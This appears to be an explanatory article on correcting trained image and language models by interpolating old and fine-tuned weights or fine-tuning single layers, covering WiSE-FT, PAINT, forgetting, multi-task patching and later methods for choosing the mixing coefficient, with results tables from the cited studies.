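# Correcting vision and language models by weight interpolation and single-layer fine-tuning

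## What does it mean to patch a trained model?

Patching a neural network means correcting a particular fault after training by changing the network's weights, while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the network does; large models have hundreds of millions or billions of them. The word "patch" comes from software, where it means a small change to a program already in use. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied it to models that classify images. There are two simple ways to patch a model. In weight interpolation, an engineer trains the model further on the task it does badly, then mixes the new weights with the old ones. In single-layer fine-tuning, the engineer trains only one layer of the network.

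CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, classifies photographs well but handwritten digits poorly, which is the kind of fault patching is meant to fix. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their captions. The best version gets 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph. That matches the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, even though CLIP used none of those labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CLIP gets 88.4%, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, which does little more than add up weighted pixel values for each digit, gets 92.5%.

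The likely cause is a lack of similar training examples. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no images that look like MNIST digits. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, using labelled digits, and accuracy rose to 99.2%. The features therefore already separate the digits almost perfectly, and most of the error arises when CLIP matches those features to words, so a repair may not have to change much.

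### Layers, loss and the parts of CLIP

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by matrices of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient,

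θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It then repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from a finished model, with weights θ0, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It ends at new weights θ1.

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder f turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder g turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In training, the encoders received batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and the loss fell when each image's vector lay close to that of its own caption and far from those of all the other captions in the batch. Classification reuses this. To sort digits, a user writes ten captions along the lines of "a photo of the number 7", encodes them as y₁ to y₁₀, and takes the one most similar to the image x:

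predicted class = argmax_i ⟨f(x), g(y_i)⟩.

This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training examples for the task, only the names of the classes. Ilharco and colleagues call these models "open-vocabulary" because the models can work with any list of class names.

In the versions of CLIP most common in patching experiments, both encoders are transformers, the architecture that language models also use. The image encoder of ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions, cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and represents each square by a vector of 1,024 numbers, much as a language model represents each word or piece of a word by a vector. The image encoder then passes the vectors through 24 layers, each of which adds its result to them instead of replacing them. This running sum is the model's representation of the input, called the residual stream.

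A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions (other squares, other words) through a weighted average, whose proportions the model computes afresh for each input. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron and also known as the feed-forward part, then works on every position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a vector h goes through the layer like this:

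u = h + Attention(h)

h′ = u + W_down σ(W_up u)

The matrix W_up expands the vector, usually to four times its width, and σ is a simple nonlinearity. W_down, the MLP down-projection, returns the result to the original width and writes it into the running representation. At a width of 1,024, W_down holds 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. This is a third of the weights in its layer and about 1.4% of those in all 24 layers. Many recent language models have a third matrix in the MLP, but the down-projection plays the same role.

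### Why retraining and plain fine-tuning fall short

One way to fix CLIP's trouble with digits is to add digits to the training data and retrain from scratch. Ilharco and colleagues tested this by training a small CLIP model on 15 million captioned images, with and without MNIST. Adding MNIST raised MNIST accuracy greatly and lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly. But retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Radford and colleagues trained their largest transformer version for 12 days on 256 graphics processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours, and Ilharco and colleagues estimate that pre-training a ViT-L/14 takes around 10,000 times as much compute as patching it. OpenAI has also kept CLIP's original training data private, so outsiders could not repeat the run even with enough compute.

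Fine-tuning on digits alone takes little compute, but it damages other abilities. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024) measured this damage in *LiNeS* using CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version with 12 layers. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight image tasks and tested each copy on the other seven. Average accuracy rose from 48.3% to 90.5% on the task a copy was trained on, but fell from 48.3% to 38.0% on the others.

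This loss of earlier abilities is forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives it a formal definition: take held-out data from the old tasks, never use it for training, and compute how much the loss on it has grown,

forgetting = L_old(θ1) − L_old(θ0).

Total forgetting is the sum of the changes over all the training steps. The paper derives an upper bound on forgetting at each step, proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. If actual forgetting follows this bound, large steps are riskiest at the start of training, when the loss on the new task is still high.

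Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP also often replaces the text encoder with an output layer for a fixed list of classes, so the model can no longer classify images by arbitrary class names. Ilharco and colleagues avoid this by freezing the text encoder and training only the image encoder. On the three tasks where they checked, freezing the text encoder made a negligible difference to accuracy.

### How far the weights move, and which ones

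Both patching methods restrict the change that fine-tuning makes. Weight interpolation restricts its size:

θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1.

The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned weights' share of the mixture, so 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. In an online demonstration of their method, PAINT, Ilharco and colleagues mix CLIP ViT-B/32 with a copy fine-tuned on MNIST. At an α of about 0.25, the mixture gains around 50 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and loses almost none on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Trying another α requires recombining the two stored sets of weights and testing the result, but no further training.

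The other restriction is on which weights can change. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) choose a set S of layers and minimise the loss on the new data over the weights in S alone, keeping θ_i = θ0_i for every layer i outside S. Single-layer fine-tuning is the case where S has one member. They argue that some layers may already be close to ideal for the new data, and that with few examples, fine-tuning the full model will change those layers needlessly and overfit. They note that this argument weakens as data becomes plentiful.

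One formula covers both restrictions if each layer gets its own coefficient:

θ_i = (1 − α_i)θ0_i + α_iθ1_i.

If α_i is the same for every layer, this is ordinary interpolation. Setting α_i = 1 for the layers in S and 0 elsewhere changes only the layers in S. Wang and colleagues use one of the many options in between, increasing the coefficient linearly with depth as α_i = γ + (1 − γ)(i − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of layers and γ is the coefficient of the first. With 12 layers and γ = 0.12, the coefficients are 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, ..., 1.

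They applied this to the fine-tuned models described above, choosing γ for each model to balance the two goals. Accuracy on the fine-tuned task fell only from 90.5% to 90.3%, while accuracy on the other seven tasks recovered from 38.0% to 48.0%, almost the original level. Shrinking the changes in the deep layers instead lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned task considerably. In these models, much of the forgetting therefore came from changes in the early layers that contributed little to accuracy on the new task.

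### Training one layer is different from copying one

The coefficients α_i in the per-layer formula don't fully determine the patched model, because a layer's fine-tuned weights θ1_i also depend on how the other layers changed during training. For example, an engineer who wants to change only layer 5 can freeze the other layers and train layer 5, or fine-tune the whole model and copy its layer 5 into the original. Both methods have α_5 = 1 and zeros elsewhere, but they use different values of θ1_5 and give different models.

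Training one layer alone can correct a model even when copying that layer from a fully fine-tuned model does not. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, with both weights starting at 1, when the correct output is four times the input. Gradient descent on both weights changes them equally and ends at a = b = 2, which is right, since 2 × 2 = 4. Copying only the new a into the original network leaves b at 1, so the output is only twice the input. Training a alone, with b fixed at 1, raises a to 4, which makes the output correct.

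In real networks, the dependence between layers can be more complicated. This is called co-adaptation, which *Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition* (2019) explains as features in different layers interacting in a complex or fragile way. A layer that has co-adapted with new versions of the layers around it may work poorly with the old versions.

Copying is not always the worse choice, though. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) compared the two procedures on groups of layers. Bandarkar and Peng fine-tuned four language models on English mathematics problems, either freezing part of each model from the start or training everything and then resetting the same part to its old weights. Average accuracy was 78.4% before fine-tuning and 80.1% after a full fine-tune. With the three divisions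 of the weights that they considered sensible, resetting gave 79.8% to 80.0% and freezing gave 79.4% to 79.8%. Freezing did not score higher in any comparison. They suggest that the discarded changes still help during training by giving it more directions in which to move. The gaps are only tenths of a point, and the experiments never isolate a single layer, so they are weak evidence about which procedure is better for one layer.

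The distinction matters most when someone draws conclusions about where an ability is located in a model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments that swap blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2, a family of language models. These swaps measure what a block contributes after being trained together with the other layers, not what it could have learned if trained alone.

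Which layer to change depends on the training method. In *Dominant-Layer ZO*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 32 layers of the language model LLaMA2-7B one at a time. They first used a memory-saving method that estimates the gradient by nudging the weights at random and comparing losses. On one of the test tasks, only four of the 32 layers helped at all, and across three tasks, training a single early layer worked at least as well as training the whole model the same way. When they repeated the experiment with ordinary gradients, most layers brought a clear improvement and none was consistently the best.

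### Success, generalisation and side effects

Every correction needs three measurements. Success on the target is performance on the faulty task, using examples not in the fine-tuning data. Generalisation is performance on related cases that the correction should also fix but that were not in the fine-tuning data. A side effect is any change in behaviour beyond the requested correction.

Patching a model on one task can improve its accuracy on a similar task, but not always. Ilharco and colleagues split EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, into two halves with different classes. Patching CLIP on one half raised accuracy on the other from 79.9% to 87.2%. But patching on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45, another set of satellite images, by 1.3 points. To check for side effects, they also test the model on a supported task, usually ImageNet, where its performance should not drop. A supported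 task is only a sample of everything else the model does, so a steady score on it cannot rule out damage elsewhere.

A patch can do well on one measurement and badly on another, as in this invented example. A wildlife camera takes 10,000 pictures a week, and its classifier mistakes most foxes at night for dogs. An engineer fine-tunes the classifier on pictures of foxes at night, then also tries a mixture of the old and new weights.

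| Pictures per week | Original | Fully fine-tuned | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 foxes at night (target) | 40% | 95% | 85% |
| 300 other foxes (related cases) | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| 9,500 other animals (side effects) | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Correct pictures in total | 9,380 | 8,980 | 9,420 |

Each week, the full fine-tune gets 170 more foxes right than the original model but 570 more of the other animals wrong, because it now labels many dogs as foxes. The mixture gains less on foxes but gets 40 more pictures right overall than the original.

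The choice between them depends on how the engineer weighs the scores. Ilharco and colleagues normally pick the α with the highest average accuracy on the patching task and the supported task, counting both equally. Here the averages are 68% for the original, 90% for the mixture and 92.5% for the full fine-tune, so their rule selects the full fine-tune, even though it makes the most mistakes of the three in use. Weighting each group by how often it appears in front of the camera would select the mixture.

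## How can mixing old and new weights correct an image model?

PAINT, the patching method of Ilharco and colleagues, extends an earlier method called WiSE-FT, which repairs a side effect of fine-tuning. Training CLIP further on ImageNet makes it better at classifying ordinary photographs but worse at recognising the same kinds of object in paintings, sketches and unusual scenes. A systematic difference like this between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found that averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones more than reverses this loss of accuracy, and often raises accuracy on ImageNet too.

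### WiSE-FT step by step

WiSE-FT starts by turning CLIP into an ordinary classifier. The text encoder converts the 1,000 ImageNet class names into 1,000 vectors, which become the columns of a matrix W0. Multiplying an image's vector f(x) by this matrix gives one score per class, so W0 can serve as the network's final layer. The original weights θ0 are then the image encoder's weights together with W0. The method has two steps:

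1. Fine-tune the image encoder and the final layer on labelled ImageNet pictures, which gives θ1.
2. Interpolate between θ0 and θ1 with a mixing coefficient α.

The mixture is a single network of the original size, so it runs as fast as either of the models it combines. Averaging the two models' outputs would require running both on every image. The method needs an original model that can already do the task to some extent, because otherwise there is no meaningful final layer to average with the trained one.

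If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights and averaging the outputs are the same thing:

f(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W0 + αW1] = (1 − α)f(x)ᵀW0 + αf(x)ᵀW1.

This equality fails when the image encoder changes too, because the network's output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights still works, apparently because fine-tuning stays in a region where the loss is low all along the line between the old and new weights.

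### Results on ImageNet and five shifted test sets

A raw score on, say, sketches is hard to interpret, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on sketches as well. Wortsman and colleagues therefore use a measure called effective robustness,

ρ = Acc_shift − β(Acc_ref).

Here Acc_ref is accuracy on ImageNet, Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is a function that predicts Acc_shift from Acc_ref. The prediction is based on models trained only on ImageNet, whose two accuracies lie close to a straight line when each accuracy p is plotted on a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)).

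Suppose models trained only on ImageNet typically get 45% on sketches when they get 80% on ImageNet, and 52% when they get 85%. A model with 80% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 15 points. If fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy to 85% but its sketch accuracy stays at 60%, its effective robustness drops to 8 points.

The version that Wortsman and colleagues published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2022 includes these accuracies for the largest CLIP transformer, in per cent:

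| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned | Mixture, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a repeat of the ImageNet test set) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 68.5 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 77.6 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
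| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.7 on the shifted sets. The mixture beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on all six tests. It gets 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, while sending a random half of the images to each model would give 81.4% and about 71%.

The exact value of α matters little here. Average accuracy on the shifted sets peaks at an α of 0.35 and ImageNet accuracy at 0.6 to 0.7, but every mixture tested from 0.45 to 0.75 beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when the shift is not known in advance. For CLIP, the best α improves on 0.5 by at most half a point on average, but by up to 2.4 points on individual test sets.

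Half-and-half mixing works less well in some other models. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points in ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, and by 2.5 points in a large transformer trained on JFT, a collection of 300 million labelled images, though both models still improved on the shifted sets. In BASIC-L, which was much stronger than CLIP to begin with, the original model got 84.1% on the shifted sets and the half-and-half mixture got only 83.4%. The best mixtures for those sets had an α of 0.1 to 0.2 and got 85.0%. When the original model is good, the best mixture can therefore be much more than half original, and using 0.5 without testing other values may lose some accuracy.

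Results on six other shifts were similar. The most surprising was on wildlife photographs from camera locations absent from the fine-tuning data. The original CLIP scored 15.5 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts every species equally, and the fine-tuned model scored 39.9. An equal mixture of the two scored 46.1, even though the original was much worse. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, fine-tuning the final layer cut accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5%. An equal mixture raised it to 89.7%, still about 6 points below the original model.

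Mixing can also improve accuracy on the task the model was fine-tuned for. On seven standard datasets, including ImageNet, the equal mixture beat the fine-tuned model by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Accuracy at identifying car models, for example, rose from 91.6% to 93.3%. The best α depends on how much training data there is. In experiments that trained only the final layer, the original model beat the fine-tuned one when there was one example per class, and small values of α worked best. Larger values worked better with more examples.

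### PAINT and the choice of α

WiSE-FT keeps a model accurate on different kinds of picture of the same classes, but its trained final layer covers only those classes. PAINT keeps CLIP's open vocabulary. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, the procedure is:

1. Write captions for the classes of the patching task (the one to improve), encode them with the frozen text encoder and use the vectors as a fixed final layer.
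2. Fine-tune the image encoder on the patching task. The standard run takes 2,000 steps with 128 images each.
3. Form the mixture for values of α from 0 to 1, and measure each one on held-out images from both the patching task and a supported task.
4. Keep the α with the highest average of the two accuracies.

With steps of 0.05, this means testing 21 mixtures, all from one fine-tuning run.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on nine tasks. They chose tasks on which, as with digits, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 10 points. The supported task was ImageNet, where the original ViT-L/14 gets 75.5%. These are the results in per cent, with a separate patched model for each row:

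| Patching task | Original | α = 0.5 | Fine-tuned | ImageNet at α = 0.5 | ImageNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (make and model) | 77.8 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 75.2 | 73.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.4 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 60.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 74.9 | 70.5 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 50.6 | 98.4 | 99.3 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| KITTI (distance to a vehicle) | 25.9 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
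| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 71.0 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.3 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 72.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.6 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 75.3 | 72.6 |

Averaging the old and new weights equally gives nearly all the accuracy of full fine-tuning on most tasks, and lowers ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.6 points. When the mixing coefficient α is chosen separately for each task, task accuracy rises by 15 to 60 points and ImageNet accuracy falls by less than one point.

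The traffic-sign patch does more damage elsewhere, though. At an α of 0.6, which is about where the selection rule would put it, ImageNet accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, falls from 78.3% to 69.7%. Ilharco and colleagues tested whether the choice of supported task matters by picking α with one supported task and scoring the result with another. This lowered the score by half a point or less in 19 of 20 pairings and by 1.3 points in the other. But those figures average over all nine patches, and half of each score is accuracy on the patching task itself, so a large loss from a single patch may not show up in them. An engineer who needs the model for small pictures should therefore include them in testing.

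### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 example

In the online demonstration for *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, an α near 0.25 repaired CLIP ViT-B/32 on MNIST at almost no cost to CIFAR-10. The fuller results, in per cent, show why there is such a good point on the line:

| α | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3 | 89.7 | 69.0 |
| 0.10 | 77.0 | 90.4 | 83.7 |
| 0.25 | 95.7 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
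| 0.35 | 98.5 | 88.7 | 93.6 |
| 0.50 | 99.4 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.6 | 70.6 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 99.6 | 42.9 | 71.3 |

Mixing works here because most of the gain on MNIST comes before accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls. Moving the first quarter of the way from the old weights to the new ones brings 47.4 of the 51.3 points gained on MNIST, without lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10. Moving the remaining three quarters adds 3.9 points on MNIST and loses 46.8 on CIFAR-10. If both accuracies had changed in proportion to α, no mixture would have been much better than the old or new weights alone.

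Under PAINT's rule, α would be about 0.35, where the average is highest. That loses one point on CIFAR-10 and gains 2.8 on MNIST. Someone who cannot accept any loss on CIFAR-10 could use 0.25 instead, without retraining.

### Early stopping, regularisation and other alternatives

There are older ways to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. Early stopping ends training before the weights have moved far. A smaller learning rate or fewer passes through the data has a similar effect. Regularisation adds a penalty for distance to the loss,

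L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ0‖²,

so that a larger λ holds the weights closer to θ0. All of these produce a range of models between the original and the fully fine-tuned one.

Ilharco and colleagues plotted accuracy on the patching task against accuracy on ImageNet for patches on MNIST, EuroSAT and SUN397, and found that weight interpolation could reproduce the trade-off that these methods offered. Interpolation needs fewer training runs, because a single run is enough to try 20 values of α, while trying 20 values of λ takes 20 runs. Early stopping is a partial exception, since one run can produce many intermediate models. However, training normally lowers the learning rate towards zero at the end, and a model saved early misses that stage. When Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison without this disadvantage, early stopping gave much the same trade-off as interpolation.

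Interpolation had more of an advantage in the ImageNet experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, where none of the learning rates, training lengths, stopping points or penalties they tried matched the best mixtures. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can harm a model without much change in its ImageNet accuracy. Two models trained with learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. Mixing with the original weights repaired even the model trained at the higher rate.

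The one alternative that kept up was another form of averaging. An exponential moving average keeps a running mean of the weights during training,

μ_t = βμ_{t−1} + (1 − β)θ_t,

where θ_t are the weights after step t and β, slightly below 1, sets how slowly the mean changes. If the mean starts at the original weights, then after T steps those weights still make up a share β^T of it. The result is exactly an interpolation with α = 1 − β^T between the original model and an average of the weights met during training. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, β^T is about 0.37 and α about 0.63. So this method works about as well as WiSE-FT because it is nearly the same method, except that the engineer must fix β before training.

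More elaborate methods sometimes do slightly better than interpolation. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight was for the original training data and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. Its trade-off was slightly better than interpolation's on MNIST and EuroSAT, but worse on SUN397. It also needs the original training data, and CLIP's is private, so Ilharco and colleagues tested it on a public reproduction of CLIP. Continuing to train on the original data alongside the new task beat interpolation on a small model they had trained themselves. It did not beat interpolation on a model trained on 400 million images, where just continuing the original training with smaller batches lowered ImageNet accuracy. Interpolation's main advantage over these methods is that it takes little compute and doesn't need the original training data.

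### Larger models are easier to patch

Patching works better on larger models. Full fine-tuning on house numbers lowers ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy by 18.7 points, from 63.4% to 44.7%, but lowers ViT-L/14's by only 2.9 points. When the old and new weights are mixed equally (α = 0.5), ViT-B/32 loses 2.9 points and ViT-L/14 loses 0.2.

To compare sizes fairly, Ilharco and colleagues measure how much accuracy is lost by having one mixture serve both tasks:

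½[max_α A_s(α) + max_α A_p(α)] − ½ max_α[A_s(α) + A_p(α)],

where A_s and A_p are the accuracies on the supported and patching tasks. The first part allows a different α for each task, and the second requires one α for both. The measure is zero if the same mixture is best at both tasks. For the house-number patch it comes to about 2.5 points in ViT-B/32 and 0.5 in ViT-L/14, and the average over the nine tasks also falls as models grow.

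Their explanation is that a large model has to change less to fit the new data. The angle between the old and new weights, treated as two long vectors, is only about one degree in all the transformers they tested. In the larger models, the angle is smaller and the image features before and after fine-tuning are more alike. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the larger versions of CLIP were also better before fine-tuning.

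How well patching works also depends on the model's architecture. OpenAI released some versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older design that builds up its representation from small neighbouring regions of the picture. Ilharco and colleagues patched four of these and found that patching was less effective than in transformers of similar size, though it again worked better in the larger networks. Results from ViT-L/14 therefore overstate how well patching would work in a small ResNet.

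Interpolation can also correct models other than CLIP. The researchers took transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and added ten outputs for the digits, with weights initially set to zero. After fine-tuning on MNIST and interpolation, the models classified more than 99% of the digits correctly and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet.

### Patching several tasks at once

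A deployed model usually has more than one fault. Ilharco and colleagues compare three ways of patching all nine tasks in a single model. Joint patching pools the data, fine-tunes once and interpolates once. Sequential patching deals with the tasks one after another, and each patched model becomes the starting point for the next patch. Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy for each task and then combines all the copies with the original:

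θ = (1 − Σα_i)θ0 + Σα_iθ1^(i).

In the table below, "average" is the mean of ImageNet accuracy and the average accuracy on the nine tasks. All accuracies are percentages. The ranges for sequential patching cover three different task orders.

| Method | ViT-B/32 average | ViT-B/32 ImageNet | ViT-L/14 average | ViT-L/14 ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 75.5 |
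| Parallel | 62.5 | 60.1 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| Sequential | 65.4–66.4 | 55.0–56.3 | 80.1–80.9 | 73.1–73.5 |
| Joint | 74.1 | 61.5 | 83.8 | 75.2 |
| A separate model for each task | 76.1 | 63.4 | 84.4 | 75.5 |

Joint patching is clearly the best method when all the data is available at once. With ViT-L/14, it comes within about half a point of using ten separate models. A jointly patched ViT-B/32 also beats the unpatched ViT-L/14 by 6.1 points on this average, although the larger model needs 12 times as much computation per image.

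Sequential patching suits faults that appear one at a time, but the forgetting accumulates. After all nine tasks, ViT-B/32 has lost 7 to 8 points on ImageNet. Sequential patching still raises the model's average by about 11 points, whereas fine-tuning on the same tasks in turn without interpolation lowers it by 4.6 points.

Parallel patching lets different teams work independently, but it dilutes each patch. Nine coefficients have too many combinations to test them all, so Ilharco and colleagues mostly gave every copy the same share, which can be at most one ninth. That is enough for some tasks. On MNIST, an α of 0.1 takes ViT-L/14 from 76.4% to 94.5%, and the model patched in parallel gets 98.4%. On KITTI, an α of 0.1 gives only 47.0% and the parallel model gets 49.6%, far below the 86.4% of full fine-tuning. Better coefficients could recover part of the loss. With just MNIST and EuroSAT,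 trying every combination on a grid raised ViT-L/14's average from 86.9% with equal shares to 90.9%.

### Does the correction reach cases outside the training data?

Ilharco and colleagues left some classes out of fine-tuning in nine tests, and accuracy on those classes rose in all nine. The gain was 7.3 points in the EuroSAT test, and the gains ranged from 0.8 points for car models to 19.4 for traffic signs, where accuracy rose from 51.7% to 71.1%. This is possible because the text encoder can still produce a vector for a class left out of fine-tuning, and the improved image features can match it.

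Patching on one dataset can also improve accuracy on another. Patching on house numbers raised MNIST accuracy from 76.4% to 93.2%. A harder test used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the model must count the objects. Ilharco and colleagues patched CLIP on scenes with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects and tested it on scenes with 3, 7 or 10. Accuracy rose from 59% to over 99%, with less than half a point lost on ImageNet. Since 3 and 10 lie outside the range used in training, the patched model did more than fill in gaps between familiar counts. But the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the result is weak evidence that the model could count people in a street.

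Typographic attacks are a test closer to real use. CLIP can mistake a written word in a picture for the object, and classify a cat as a dog because a note beside it has the word "dog" on it. To correct this fault, Ilharco and colleagues generated training data automatically by printing wrong class names on SUN397 scene photographs in random fonts, sizes and colours. For the test, they asked people to stick handwritten notes on real objects and photograph them. None of the objects or written words in the resulting 110 pictures were SUN397 classes. The model had to choose between the object and the word on the note.

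Patching on the artificial data raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the real photographs by 41 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one. On 110 photographs, that is about 45 more correct answers, too many to be explained by chance. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack before patching, but also easier to repair. The test covers only one form of attack, a note in plain view, and the model had to choose between only two answers, which is easier than choosing among hundreds of classes. The test does show that an engineer can correct a fault without collecting real examples of it, if the artificial ones are similar enough to real ones. Other researchers have tried to repair the same weakness by editing a single layer with one example.

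### Later ways to choose α

WiSE-FT and PAINT use one α for every layer and every image. Work since 2024 has relaxed both restrictions. Wang and colleagues' depth-dependent coefficients vary α by layer, keeping the early layers close to the original. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) provides further evidence that layers differ. It studies sharpness in CLIP, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Models with low sharpness are often thought to generalise better. For mixtures of original and fine-tuned CLIP models, the sharpness of the whole network did not reliably predict accuracy on shifted data, but the sharpness of certain layers, which the paper calls stragglers, correlated with it. If a few layers determine how well a mixture does, using the same α for every layer may be a poor compromise. This evidence is correlational, though, and does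 not by itself provide a better α for those layers.

*DaWin* (2024) varies α with the input. It runs both models on an image and computes the entropy of each model's predicted probabilities, H = −Σp log p, which is low when a model is confident and high when it is unsure. The more confident model then gets the larger share. In its simplest form, the rule is

α(x) = e^(−H₁(x)) / (e^(−H₀(x)) + e^(−H₁(x))),

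where H₀ and H₁ are the entropies of the original and fine-tuned models. Suppose there are two classes, and the fine-tuned model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the original gives 50% each. The entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, and α comes out at about 0.59.

Confidence is a reasonable guide if each model is more confident on the images it handles well. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned only CLIP's final layer. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, while the original was more confident on shifted images. Confidence is a poor guide when a model is confidently wrong, so DaWin first rescales the models' confidence using held-out images from the fine-tuning task. This correction may not work on images that are very different from those.

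Varying α by image is also less simple than WiSE-FT, because both models must process each image before a mixture can classify it. To avoid building a new network for every image, DaWin sorts the coefficients into a few groups, between two and five in its experiments with ImageNet models, and builds one mixture per group. By default, it groups the coefficients for all the test images at once, which suits a stored photo archive better than a camera whose images must be classified immediately.

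*Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling* (Döbler, Feil and colleagues, 2024) also adjusts α while the model is in use. It searches for the mixture whose predictions have the lowest entropy, using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new value to try based on the results of earlier trials. This needs no labels, so it can respond to a shift that nobody foresaw. But low entropy only means that the mixture is confident, so one that is confidently wrong would also score well.

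The benefits of fine-tuning methods look less certain when tests measure more than accuracy. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares standard fine-tuning with seven alternatives, including WiSE-FT. It also measures calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the ability to detect images unlike any of the known classes. The results were mixed, and balancing accuracy against these other goals remained difficult. High accuracy on shifted images therefore does not show that a patched model's confidence can be trusted.

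Engineers still use the basic method on newer models. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) applies it to a version of SigLIP 2, Google's image-and-text model, fine-tuned to find clothing and accessories. The developers tried ten values of α, measured each resulting model's lead over two baseline models on every benchmark, and kept the α whose smallest lead was largest. This rule is stricter than PAINT's because a large gain on one benchmark cannot make up for a loss on another.

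However, they chose α on the same benchmarks they used for evaluation, whereas PAINT uses separate held-out images. They argue that the risk of overfitting is minimal because there is only one number to choose. That is plausible with ten candidates, but the best score will still tend to be slightly too high. The project is therefore better evidence that the method remains practical than that its gains are as large as before. The detailed measurements of those gains come from CLIP and other models from 2021 and 2022. A patch has less to improve in a newer model that is already accurate on a task, and a strong original model may need an α much smaller than 0.5, as BASIC-L showed.

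## Why does averaging two sets of weights work, and when does it fail?

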